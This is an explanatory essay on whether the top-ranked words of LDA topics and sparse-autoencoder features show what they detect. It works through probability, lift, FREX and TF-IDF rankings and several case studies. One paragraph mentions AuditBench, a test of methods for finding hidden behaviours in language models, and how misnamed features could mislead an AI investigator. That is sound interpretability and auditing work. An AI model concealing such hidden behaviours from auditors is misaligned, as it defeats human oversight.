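# Do the top words of a topic or learned feature tell us what it detects?

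## How topics and features get their names

Topic models and sparse autoencoders break language data into parts that nobody defined beforehand. A topic model takes a collection of documents and returns topics, often between twenty and a few hundred, each a pattern of words that tend to occur together. A sparse autoencoder takes the internal activity of a language model and returns thousands of features, each a pattern in that activity that is strong at some words and absent at most others. Both methods return numbers without names, so researchers usually name each component (a topic, feature or single neuron) by ranking the vocabulary for it, reading the top words and writing a phrase that fits them. For example, a list that begins "school, students, schools, education, teachers" gets the name "Education".

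Charts, archive summaries and studies of language models then use the name without the list of top words, and readers take it as a description of what the topic or feature detects. Whether the top words justify that reading depends on which scores were used to rank them.

### Topics

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It rests on an imaginary recipe for writing documents. The analyst first fixes the number of topics, k. Each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and a table β holds all of them, with one row per topic and one column per word. Each document has its own mixture θ, a set of k shares that add up to one. To write a document, the recipe draws θ at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution whose draws are themselves sets of shares). Then,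 for each word position, it draws a topic assignment z according to θ, and a word according to the row of β for that topic. The chance of seeing word w at any position is therefore

p(w | θ, β) = Σ_z p(w | z, β) p(z | θ).

Suppose a document is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "school" has probability 0.02 in A and 0.001 in B. Then "school" has probability 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143 at each position in that document.

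Nobody thinks that writers follow this recipe. To fit the model, the algorithm starts from the words alone, ignoring their order, and searches for the β and the θs that make those words probable. Blei's *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, a later essay for humanities scholars, explains why the resulting topics tend to look like subjects. The fit favours concentrating each topic on few words and using few topics in each document. These aims conflict, and the compromise puts words that often occur in the same documents into the same topic. Such words tend to be about the same subject, but this is a regularity of language that the algorithm does not check. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues write that they use the word "topics" for its intuitive appeal and "make no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

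In the same paper, Blei and colleagues took 16,000 Associated Press articles, removed very common words, fitted 100 topics and printed the 15 most probable words for four of them, which they named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The "Education" list starts with words about schools, but further down it includes Bennett (presumably William Bennett, the US education secretary in the late 1980s), Manigat and Namphy, and it ends with Haiti. Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were Haitian leaders of the same period. The topic gives high probability to words about schooling and words from news about Haiti, but its name covers only schooling.

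A fitted model can also estimate θ for a new document, and a topic's share of the document is its activation there. Blei and colleagues tried this on an article that wasn't used to fit the model, about grants from the Hearst Foundation to New York arts institutions. Four of the 100 topics each had an expected count of at least one word, and the rest had expected counts near zero. Because the model ignores word order, it assigned the words in "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several topics.

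### Neurons and learned features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number there. Many neurons are hard to name because they are active on inputs with nothing in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a web server) and Korean text. They suspect that the network represents more distinct things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

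A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover those combinations. Write x for the list of neuron activations at one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular pattern of neuron activations), and each f(x) is the strength of that pattern at this token. A feature is one such direction together with its strength. The encoder half of the SAE computes the strengths: it takes a weighted sum of the neuron activations, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder half holds the directions. Training penalises errors in the approximation and also penalises the total strength of the features, so that at any one token nearly all of them are at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and they studied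 most closely a run that produced 4,096 features.

Feature 3450 in that run is active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and the researchers named it "Arabic script". They chose this feature partly because a program can easily check the name by recognising Arabic characters. This makes it a useful case, since most feature names have no such check.

### From the list to the name

Topics and features get their names in the same way. Someone chooses how to rank the words, keeps perhaps the top five to twenty, and gives them to a person or a language model, who writes a phrase as the name. *Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, criticises the habit of labelling topics from their top five to ten words.

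Researchers name features from two different rankings of tokens. The first orders tokens by how active the feature was on them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) runs about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through the model GPT-OSS-20B, records each feature's highest activation on each distinct token, and uses the top five tokens as the label, with no written description. Of 131,072 features, 99.0% got a label, and the rest were never active. The second ranking, called vocabulary projection, orders the vocabulary by how much the feature raises each token's score as the model's next output. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a language model drafts a short description from the top tokens in a ranking of this kind, and one of the authors checked a set of the drafts against the tokens.

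A feature's name can depend on which list of tokens the namer sees. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has a naming method whose prompt contains 24 tokens around the point of highest activation, the token at that peak, and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. The method can also use the tokens that come immediately after each peak. In Neuronpedia's example, an older method had given one feature the vague name "citation numbers". The token after every peak was "8", and the new method named the feature "say 8". The feature's most promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8, so a namer with only that list would have missed the pattern.

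*Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues, 2026) shows how topic naming works now. The study used a successor to LDA that groups whole pages by similarity of meaning, then extracts keywords, favouring words that are common in one cluster and uncommon in the others. The language model Llama 3.1 then wrote a label of at most four words for each cluster. From "product, bought, vendor, shipping, escrow, bitcoin" it produced "Online Shopping". The label is fair, but it would suit any retail website and doesn't reflect "escrow" and "bitcoin", the two words that point most clearly to an illicit market. According to the main text, the model worked from keywords and example documents, but the prompt printed in the appendix has a slot for keywords only.

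Two annotators then reviewed every label, corrected some, and merged clusters that seemed to overlap, which reduced 85 topics to 55. Their agreement was very high (Cohen's κ, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.96 out of a possible 1). This is more careful than naming topics from a bare list of words. But their agreement shows that two people drew the same conclusions from the same material, not how well the names fit pages that neither of them had read.

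### Three questions behind one name

People read a name like "Arabic script" or "Education" as the answer to several questions at once. Three of them need separate answers.

| Question | For a topic | For a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Which words does the component produce or promote? | Words with high probability in the topic's row of β | Tokens whose output scores rise when the feature is active |
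| Which inputs is it active on? | Documents in which the topic has a large share | Tokens and passages at which the feature is strong |
| Which changes to the input would change its activation? | Edits that would raise or lower the topic's share | Edits that would raise or lower the feature's strength |

Saying that a component detects something is a claim about which inputs activate it and what changes would alter its activation. The words it produces are separate from what it detects, just as a smoke alarm produces noise but detects smoke.

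For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues measured both the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Their model often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, and the feature is typically active on the last token of a split letter. The tokens it promotes include \xd8 and \xd9, codes for single bytes that are often the first half of a letter. The feature is therefore active where one letter ends and promotes the start of the next, which makes sense in a network that predicts the next token. As a result, the two lists of tokens differ even though this feature has an unusually clear name.

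Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That second share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5, so the name describes strong activations very well but weak ones poorly. The name is also too broad, because in a random sample of text the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different feature was active in exactly those places.

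An entry on Neuronpedia shows a wider gap between the lists. One feature of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has the label "the name 'Max'", and the tokens it most promotes are "imus", "imil", "imize", "Payne" and "imal". These tokens continue "Max", as in Maximus, Maximilian, maximize, maximal and the video-game character Max Payne. Someone who saw only that list might well have labeled the feature "word endings". The tokens "imize" and "imal" also suggest that the feature might be active on the letters "Max" at the start of any word, in which case the label is too narrow.

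Possibilities like these occur together in ordinary text, so only a change to the input can separate them. The Arabic feature could depend on the script or on the languages that use it. It also activates on Farsi and Urdu, which are not closely related to Arabic, and this favours the script. A more direct test would be to write an Arabic sentence in Latin letters and see whether the activation disappears. For an LDA topic, the mathematics rules out some possibilities. Shuffling a document's words cannot change the likelihood the model assigns to any mixture of topics, so a topic cannot detect anything that depends on word order, whatever its name suggests.

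Researchers who study neurons and features also separate what activates them from what they do in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats any description of a feature as a hypothesis, and distinguishes descriptions that predict what makes the feature active from those that predict what it contributes to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* separates the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept from the claim that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. The causal claim goes beyond detection because it concerns what happens inside the model after the neuron is active. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that is active on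 full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. "Full stops" correctly describes its inputs in both cases.

### Browsing, and what comes after it

There is still a good case for naming components from their top words, partly because it is cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimated that automatically naming 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with one language model or $8,500 with a stronger one, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Those estimates are for a method that uses example passages, and ranking words alone is even cheaper. No reader could go through 1.5 million features, or 16,000 news articles, without this kind of help. The lists also usually look sensible. Despite the Haitian names in its list, the label "Education" would lead most people to the right part of the Associated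 Press archive.

Moreover, a reader who is browsing finds out quickly when a name is wrong. Goldstone and Underwood (2012), in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History of Literary Scholarship?*, fitted topic models to a century of articles in a leading journal of literary studies. Underwood put his 150 topics on a clickable map and labelled each with its most salient word, unless that word was already in use for another topic or seemed misleading. Pointing at a topic brings up more of its words, and clicking on most topics leads to further information. One topic, headed by "structure, pattern, form, unity", looks like structuralism, the mid-century movement associated with Claude Lévi-Strauss. Goldstone and Underwood looked at the articles where it was most prominent and found appeals to symmetry, Neoplatonism and Renaissance numerology, with none of the expected structuralists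 in the top four. The topic also began to rise in the 1940s, a decade or more before the movement is supposed to have spread. The misleading word did no harm here and arguably helped, since the two scholars checked the articles and arrived at a better question. Blei similarly defends topic models as a way to point scholars towards evidence that they must still interpret themselves.

That defence weakens once a name goes into a table. In the dark-web study, Llama named the second-largest cluster "Membership Status", and the annotators changed this to "Forum Reputation", which the paper defines as user trust, ratings and credibility. Ricaldi and colleagues then report that Forum Reputation makes up 13.83% of the corpus and has declined steeply. The share comes from the clustering, so it would be the same under either name, but the finding would be different. A large but shrinking body of discussion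 about trust among criminals would interest an investigator, but if the pages only display members' ranks, the decline may reflect only a change in how forums lay out their pages. The annotators may well have chosen correctly, but if they didn't, the table misdescribes what the 13.83% measures, and its readers can't click through to an article to check.

Feature names can be similarly important in safety work. *AuditBench* (2026) tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models. One of its tools gives an AI investigator SAE features from the suspect model, with ready-made explanations. A second language model first discards features marked as low-level or syntactic, as well as positions in the text where the active features do not seem to form a coherent group. If those judgements rely on the explanations, as the set-up suggests, a misnamed feature can be discarded before the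 investigator sees it, or can lead the investigator to look for a behaviour that the suspect model does not have.

Early results give some reason for caution about automatic naming. OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Most scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8, the level at which OpenAI counted an explanation as covering most of the neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI warned that even a high score reflects a correlation that might fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined the same set and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. GPT-4 is an old model, and neurons are harder to name than SAE features, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for current catalogues. But labels written by better models still need testing. Lamsiyah and colleagues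 class a label supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask at a minimum that the description predict activation on unseen passages, including passages where the feature should stay inactive.

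## What a topic's top words measure

The word lists behind names like "Education" usually rank words by β, the probability of each word given the topic. Williams, Arman and colleagues (2024), in *Topic Modelling*, described each topic by its ten most probable tokens. *Enteric Methane Emission in Livestock Sector*, a study of nearly 1,300 scientific papers, labelled nine topics using the ten words with the highest β in each and the types of article it contained. A ranking by β shows which words are most likely to appear when the topic is present, but detection depends on how strongly a word indicates that the topic is present.

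### Two conditional probabilities

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(topic | word) = p(word | topic) × p(topic) / p(word)

Here p(topic) is the topic's share of all the words in the corpus, and p(word) is the word's frequency in the corpus.

Suppose a topic about law accounts for 100,000 words of a one-million-word corpus. "Court" has a probability of 0.02 in the topic and a frequency of 0.01 in the corpus, so 2,000 of its 10,000 occurrences come from the topic, and p(topic | "court") is 0.20. "Habeas" has a probability of only 0.001 in the topic and a frequency of 0.000105 in the corpus, so 100 of its 105 occurrences come from the topic, and p(topic | "habeas") is about 0.95. A list ranked by probability in the topic puts "court" far above "habeas", which may not make the list at all, even though an occurrence of "habeas" is much more likely to come from the topic.

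Real topics overlap in the same way. Murdock (2019), in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, shows three topics from a model of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "State" is the second most probable word in a topic about politics (0.014), the sixth in one about consciousness (0.008) and the second in one about quantum mechanics (0.016). If these three topics were equally common and no others used the word, 42% of the occurrences of "state" would come from the quantum mechanics topic, despite its high rank there. Murdock warns against treating LDA as sorting words into groups, because every topic gives some probability to every word.

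### How the model assigns a word inside a document

The 20% for "court" is an average over the whole corpus. Inside a document, the model also takes account of the document's mixture of topics, θ. The probability that a particular occurrence of word w came from topic k is

p(topic k | word w, document) = θ_k β_kw / Σ_j θ_j β_jw

where the sum runs over all the topics. Taddy (2011), in *On Estimation and Selection for Topic Models*, uses this formula to divide each document's word counts among the topics while fitting the model.

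Suppose a document mixes the law topic, in which "court" has probability 0.02, with a sport topic, in which it has probability 0.01. If the mix is 60% law and 40% sport, the probability that a word in the document is "court" and comes from the law topic is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. For the sport topic, it is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. An occurrence of "court" therefore belongs to the law topic with probability 0.012 / 0.016 = 0.75. If the mix is 10% law and 90% sport, the two products are 0.002 and 0.009, and the probability falls to 0.18. It falls because the rest of the document is different, even though the word and both topics are the same.

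The probability that "habeas" belongs to the law topic depends less on the document. If the rival topic gives "habeas" its average probability outside the law topic (about 0.0000056), then in a document that is only 1% law, an occurrence of "habeas" has a 0.64 probability of belonging to the law topic, compared with 0.02 for "court".

This is circular, because the mixture determines the assignments and the words determine the mixture. Fitting algorithms handle this by repetition. The one Murdock used starts by giving every word a random topic, then goes through the words repeatedly, updating each assignment based on all the others.

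Taddy's equations also show how much one occurrence of a word changes a topic's activation in a document. Leaving aside the prior, each occurrence of w contributes β_kw / Σ_j θ_j β_jw, the word's probability in the topic divided by its probability in the document. A value above 1 raises the topic's share and a value below 1 lowers it. In the document that is 10% law, the value is 1.8 for "court" and 9.5 for "habeas". A word that is equally probable in every topic has a value of 1, so it has no effect on the mixture however often it occurs, even if it is at the top of a topic's list.

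### Rankings that discount common words

Several other rankings try to correct for this. The simplest is lift, which Taddy used to summarise topics:

lift = p(word | topic) / p(word)

By Bayes' rule, lift equals p(topic | word) divided by p(topic). Since p(topic) is the same for every word in a topic's list, ranking words by lift gives the same order as ranking them by p(topic | word). In a model of restaurant reviews, one of Taddy's topics has the top phrases "another minute", "flag down", "over minute", "wait over" and "arrive after" (word endings restored), which suggest slow service.

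Lift is unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs only once in a corpus and the model assigns that occurrence to the law topic, the word gets the highest possible lift for that topic. This was probably rare in Taddy's vocabulary of 2,804 two-word phrases, but most vocabularies are much larger. In *Re-Ranking Words to Improve Interpretability of Automatically Generated Topics*, Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson (2019) fitted 50 topics to about 33,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of some 52,000 words. One topic's most probable words were "space, museum, years, history, science, earth". They then re-ranked the words by dividing each word's probability in the topic by the sum of its probabilities in all the topics, which gives the same ranking as lift when the topics are equally common. The top words became "pincus, abrams, downey, gettysburg, particles, sims", which make the subject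 hard to guess.

Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, an interactive tool for exploring topic models, combine probability and lift in a score they call relevance:

relevance = λ log p(word | topic) + (1 − λ) log lift

The weight λ runs from 0, which ranks terms by lift, to 1, which ranks them by probability. In the law example, "court" ranks above "habeas" only when λ is more than about 0.34. The choice of λ can change a list completely. One of Sievert and Shirley's topics came mostly from an online discussion group about motorcycles, with some posts about cars and electronics. At λ = 1, its top five terms are "out", "up" and three placeholders for email addresses and numbers. At λ = 1/3, they are "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights". The second list is far more informative, although some readers might still think the topic is plumbing.

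FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity, uses ranks instead of the raw values. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, define a word's exclusivity as its rate of use in the topic divided by the sum of its rates in a chosen set of comparison topics. They find the fraction of the vocabulary that scores no higher than the word on frequency (F) and on exclusivity (E), and combine the two fractions:

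FREX = 1 / (w/E + (1 − w)/F)

The weight w is usually 0.5, as in *Evolving Voices Based on Temporal Poisson Factorisation* (2024), which uses FREX to choose the words for labelling topics by hand. This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two fractions. A word at the 99th percentile for frequency and the 50th for exclusivity scores 0.66, while a word at the 80th percentile for both scores 0.80. Very common words therefore score low, as do words that are exclusive only because they are rare.

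FREX still depends on good estimates of exclusivity, which LDA does not provide for rare words. Airoldi and Bischof found that LDA gave its highest exclusivity scores to words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the corpus. They also asked crowdworkers to spot a word from another topic that had been inserted into a five-word list, which tests whether the list is coherent but not whether a name for the topic is accurate. With 50 or 100 topics, reordering LDA's words by FREX barely helped. FREX lists from their own model, which keeps a word's rates similar across topics unless there is good evidence that they differ, did much better.

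Class-based TF-IDF is the default in BERTopic, a popular tool that, like the one in the dark-web study, treats groups of similar documents as topics. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, joins all the documents in a group into one long text and scores each word by

score = (frequency in the group) × log(1 + A / total frequency)

where A is the average number of words per group. The first factor favours words that are common in the group, and the second favours words that are rare overall. Because each document belongs to one group only, the frequencies include everything in those documents, even passages on other subjects. Grootendorst also notes that the top words may be so similar to one another that some of them add nothing.

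The weak point of this score is stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". The logarithm shrinks their scores but never to zero, even for a word that is equally common in every group. BERTopic's documentation says that frequent words can remain among a topic's top words, and describes an option that takes the square root of a word's frequency in the group. The *tips and tricks* page recommends removing stop words only after grouping the documents, because the language model that compares them needs complete sentences.

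The table below applies these scores to the law example, with "the" added at a frequency of 0.06 in every topic. It assumes ten topics of equal size and gives each word the same frequency across the other nine. The FREX row treats the three words as the whole vocabulary. The last row is a score that Blei and John Lafferty proposed in 2009, in which the average is the geometric mean of the word's probabilities in all the topics.

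| Ranking | "the" | "court" | "habeas" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the topic | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.001 | "the" |
| Lift | 1 | 2 | 9.5 | "habeas" |
| Relevance, λ = 0.6 | −1.69 | −2.07 | −3.24 | "the" |
| FREX, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | "court" |
| Class-based TF-IDF | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.007 | "the" |
| Probability × log(probability / average) | 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 | "court" |

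Analysts usually delete stop words before they list a topic's top words, so "the" would rarely appear. But every corpus has its own equivalents, such as "said" in news reports, which standard stop-word lists may not include.

### Which ranking leads people to the right name

Sievert and Shirley tested their score on 29 colleagues at AT&T Labs. They fitted 50 topics to 13,695 posts from 20 online discussion groups. For each topic, a participant saw five terms, ranked with a randomly chosen λ, and picked one of three group names. The correct answer was the group that contributed the most words to the topic. For topics of medium difficulty, the fitted curve peaked at about 70% correct when λ was around 0.6. It was about 63% near λ = 1, which gives the usual ranking, and 53% near λ = 0, which ranks terms by lift alone.

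The advantage over the usual ranking is modest, and the participants were researchers who already knew something about topic models. For many topics, λ made little difference. All 29 participants identified the same seven topics correctly and got the same one wrong. Most of that topic's words came from the Christianity group, but "islam" or "quran" was among its top five terms at every value of λ, so everyone chose "Miscellaneous Religion".

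Alokaili and colleagues tested something closer to detection. Crowdworkers read a news article and chose which of six word lists fitted it best. The correct list came from a topic that made up at least 60% of the article, and the other five came from topics that each made up less than 30%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Ranking | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
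| Probability in the topic | 64 | 67 | 69 |
| Probability divided by its sum over topics | 55 | 48 | 64 |
| Probability × log(probability / average) | 70 | 76 | 74 |
| Probability × log(all documents / documents with the word) | 73 | 70 | 72 |

Each figure is based on 240 answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. But both scores that combine a word's probability in the topic with its rarity elsewhere beat the usual ranking by probability alone at every list length, and five words chosen by either score did at least as well as 20 chosen by probability. Ranking by exclusivity did worst at every length. Song and colleagues (2009) had found it the best, but their study used a single annotator per task, who judged whether the words in a list were important. Alokaili and colleagues argue that people who can't tell what a topic is about can't reliably judge which of its words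 matter.

The ranking closest to p(topic | word) does badly at helping people recognise a topic because the most telling words are missing from most of the documents. In 10,000 words of text from the law topic, "habeas" occurs about ten times and "court" about 200 times. A person who knows only the rarest and most exclusive words will seldom find any of them in an article. Alokaili and colleagues found the same pattern without human judges when they used the top words as search queries. On medical abstracts, five-word queries scored 0.174 with Blei and Lafferty's ranking, 0.142 with the usual ranking and 0.020 with the exclusivity ranking, on a scale where 1 means that every relevant document comes first.

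Participants in both studies chose from a few options, which is easier than writing a name from scratch. The results support ranking words by a balance of frequency and exclusivity, but they don't show which formula is best. A ranking that does better on average also may not lead to a better name for a particular topic.

### One topic, two names

FREX is the better ranking on average, but it probably gives the worse name for one topic in Airoldi and Bischof's study. They fitted their model to Reuters news stories that professional editors had already sorted into categories, so each topic had a known label. For the category "Defense Contracts", the list of most frequent words (with their endings restored) begins "said, contract, million, system, force, defence". The FREX list begins "fighter, defence, missile, force", and its 14 words do not include "contract". The category had no siblings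 in the editors' scheme, so Airoldi and Bischof measured exclusivity against its parent category, "Contracts", where the word "contract" is presumably just as common. Someone naming the topic from the FREX list might well call it "Military" or "Weapons", which would fit battlefield reports as well as stories about aircraft orders.

For the category "Environment", by contrast, the FREX list has the advantage. It begins "Greenpeace, environment, pollution, waste, emissions", while the frequency list begins "said, would, environment, year, state, nuclear".

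Both lists are accurate in each case, because they reflect different properties of the same topic. A different ranking might have changed the name of the topic that Blei and colleagues called "Education". Manigat and Namphy, the Haitian leaders near the end of that topic's list, are rare in most news, so a ranking by lift would probably have moved them towards the top, and a reader might have called the topic "Haiti". A name taken from top words should therefore come with the ranking that produced them, including the value of λ or w and, for FREX, the topics used for comparison.

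## What the top words leave out

A list of ten words shows only a small part of a topic, however the words are ranked, and someone who has only the list can't tell what is missing. Benjamin Schmidt, the historian who wrote *Words Alone*, fit LDA to data he could draw on a map, which let him see a whole topic at once.

### Topics made of places

The data came from the logbooks of American ships, which the naval officer Matthew Maury collected in the 19th century and climatologists later digitised. Schmidt treated each voyage as a text and the ship's position on each day, rounded to a tenth of a degree, as a word. A ship that spent two days docked in Boston produced the same word twice. This gave him about 11,000 texts and 600,000 words, and apart from the ten most common positions, their frequencies followed roughly the same pattern as word frequencies in a language. He fitted nine topics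 and drew a map for each, shading all the positions the model assigned to it and marking the ten most frequent in red.

In one topic, seven of the ten red points suggest transatlantic shipping, and Schmidt writes that he might have given the topic that name if he had seen only the list. The shading shows the route between the US east coast and England, but it also shows Pacific whaling grounds, which make up a substantial part of the topic even though none of the ten points lies in them. Other lists were less misleading. One topic covers the whole route home from Calcutta and Bombay, but almost all of its top points are in the Strait of Malacca. Another looks like a Gulf of Mexico topic from its top ten points, but it extends from New York to Rio de Janeiro.

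The whaling grounds are probably missing from the list because whalers roam over a wide area and seldom record the same tenth of a degree twice, while merchant ships wait in port and follow established routes, so their positions recur. Suppose a topic gives half of its probability to 100 shipping positions (0.005 each) and the other half to 5,000 whaling positions (0.0001 each). The first 100 places in the list would all go to shipping positions, even though whaling makes up half of the topic. The same thing can happen in text when one subject has a few stock terms and the other has a varied vocabulary. A ranking that discounts common words might not help, since both sets of positions may be equally exclusive to the topic.

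Schmidt calls this exercise, which uses positions instead of words, an extreme test of LDA and has no doubt that the method works better on language.

### How much of a topic ten words cover

For topics made of real words, adding up the probabilities of the listed words shows how much the list leaves out. In the three topics that Murdock prints from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the top ten words account for only 10% to 12% of each topic's probability. About nine in ten words that the model draws from the politics topic, for example, are therefore not on its list.

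Murdock also counted how many words it takes to reach half of a topic's probability, using a 200-topic model of the full text of more than 600 books that Charles Darwin read between 1837 and 1860. It takes 530 words for the most prevalent topic, and between 300 and 600 across all topics. These counts may be higher than usual because, in most of the experiments, Murdock first removed the most frequent words, which made up half of all the text, and this leaves a flatter distribution.

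A name based on a topic's top words can still fit the rest of a long word list. The list for the most prevalent topic begins "theory, physical, facts, philosophy", and when Murdock read all 530 words, they were mostly the same kind of abstract vocabulary. The second most prevalent topic begins "circumstance, prove, observation, observe", which suggests writing about observation and experiment, and its longer list confirmed that impression. But the books in which this topic was most concentrated were mainly about domesticated animals and farming, including a treatise on breeding and an account of Russian sheep. The top words indicate a way of writing, but not that subject.

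### One topic, two vocabularies

LDA gives each topic one fixed distribution over words. If a topic has the same share of a journal in 1920 and in 1990, a chart of the topic will suggest that the journal was equally interested in the same subject in both years. Schmidt tested this assumption on the literary journal *PMLA*. He fitted 125 topics to its 3,500 longest articles, about half of those that Goldstone and Underwood had used in their study. One topic's list began "grant, state, twain, language, foreign, bs, teachers", which he thought a reader might reasonably connect with education and nationalism in the late-19th-century United States.

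Schmidt used the model's word-by-word assignments to sort the words in this topic by year of publication, then split them at the median, 1959. The earlier half begins "grant, state, bs, ba, teachers, language" and seems to be about land-grant universities, which American states founded with the proceeds of federal land. The later half begins "twain, language, mark, clemens, foreign" and seems to be about Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens. "BS" and "BA", presumably the degrees, are the third and fourth most common words in the earlier half but rank 115th and 570th in the later one. A name based on the combined list would fit neither half, and a chart of the topic over time would show two subjects as one continuous subject.

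Schmidt picked this topic because it was one of the worst. He used the default settings of MALLET, a popular topic-modelling program, and kept the first model it produced. But he describes the case as far from unique among the 70 or so English-language topics. The *Code Appendix for “Words Alone”* shows how he looked for others. He counted each topic's ten most common words in each half and calculated the correlation between the two sets of counts on a logarithmic scale. He then plotted the 12 topics with the lowest correlations and another 12 chosen at random.

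One of the worst 12 topics would have been called "Jewish fiction". Before 1994 it is largely a mixture of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and 19th-century Russian novelists, and afterwards it is much more about the Arab world. Schmidt points out that a scholar might mistake this for a change in the journal's political sympathies. The random sample did better, although it includes a topic on Italian matters that is heavily about the British Museum before 1924 and about Dante and Petrarch afterwards. The two samples show that topics do drift in this way, but not what proportion of them people would misname as a result.

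Words also move from one topic to another over time. "Represent" and its variants appear in three topics before 1960, mostly in a topic about criticism and meaning in the 1960s and 1970s, and overwhelmingly in a topic whose top words include "language, narrative, text, trans" from 1980 onwards. Schmidt suggests that the right name for this last topic may be "generic 1980s literary language". If so, historians would learn nothing from finding that it peaked in the 1980s.

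### Boxes with known properties

Nobody has a list of the true subjects of *PMLA* to compare with the topics. J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing researcher, constructed a case where the right answer was known. He used factor analysis, an older method that social scientists use to reduce many measurements to a few underlying factors. A number called a loading shows how closely each measurement is related to each factor. Researchers name a factor after the measurements with the largest loadings, much as they name a topic after its top words.

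Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, imagined an analyst called Tom Swift who has to classify 63 solid metal boxes and has read nothing about geometry or metals. The boxes vary randomly in size, and seven are made of each of nine metals. Swift's staff take 11 measurements of each box. Six of these, such as volume and weight, can be calculated from the other five (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound).

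Swift's analysis produced three factors, which accounted for 90.7% of the variation in the data. He named them from the measurements with loadings of at least 0.7, ignoring the sign.

| Swift's name | Measurements with large loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

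The first factor merges thickness and width, and the second merges density and cost. When Swift added nine more properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, he got five factors, which he named with much difficulty "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length". He could not tell from the high percentage of variation explained that anything was wrong.

Armstrong also shows how such a result could fail on new objects. A very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube but a much smaller volume. In these boxes, however, surface area and volume are so closely correlated (0.969) that Swift might conclude they measure the same thing.

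*Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2003) repeated the analysis on a reconstruction of the data and printed all the loadings, including those below Swift's cut-off. Total edge length, which Swift had listed only under "compactness", had a loading of 0.65 on that factor and 0.76 on the one he called "shortness". Surface area had loadings of 0.80 and 0.59 on the same two factors. The cut-off had hidden how much the factors overlapped, as the list of ten positions hid the whaling grounds.

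### Checking the words behind the list

Anyone with a fitted topic model can repeat Schmidt's test by grouping all the words assigned to a topic according to date, author or source and comparing the lists. Grouping by source is worthwhile because many collections combine several archives. Murdock warns that some topics in such a collection may reflect the archive a text came from, and mentions a topic containing "8vo" (a book size) and "vols". These words came from the books' opening pages, and the topic followed changes in publishing practice instead of content.

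Two lists will always differ a little by chance, especially in their rarer words. Mimno and Blei, in *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, set out a way to tell whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. LDA assumes that once the topic of a word is settled, nothing else about the document affects which word appears. If that is true of a topic about the navy, "iron" should make up the same proportion of the topic's words in the 1830s as in the 1880s, apart from random variation. Mimno and Blei measure departures from this with a quantity called mutual information:

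MI = Σ_w Σ_t [N(w,t) / N] log [N(w,t) N / (N(t) N(w))]

Here N(w,t) is the number of times word w occurs in the topic during period t, N(w) is the word's total over all periods, N(t) is the number of words in the topic during period t, and N is the number of words in the topic overall. If every word makes up the same proportion of the topic in every period, MI is zero.

Suppose a topic has 1,000 words in each of two periods, and "twain" occurs 40 times, all in the second period. Its contribution to mutual information is (40 / 2,000) × log(40 × 2,000 / (1,000 × 40)) = 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. If it occurred 20 times in each period, its contribution would be zero.

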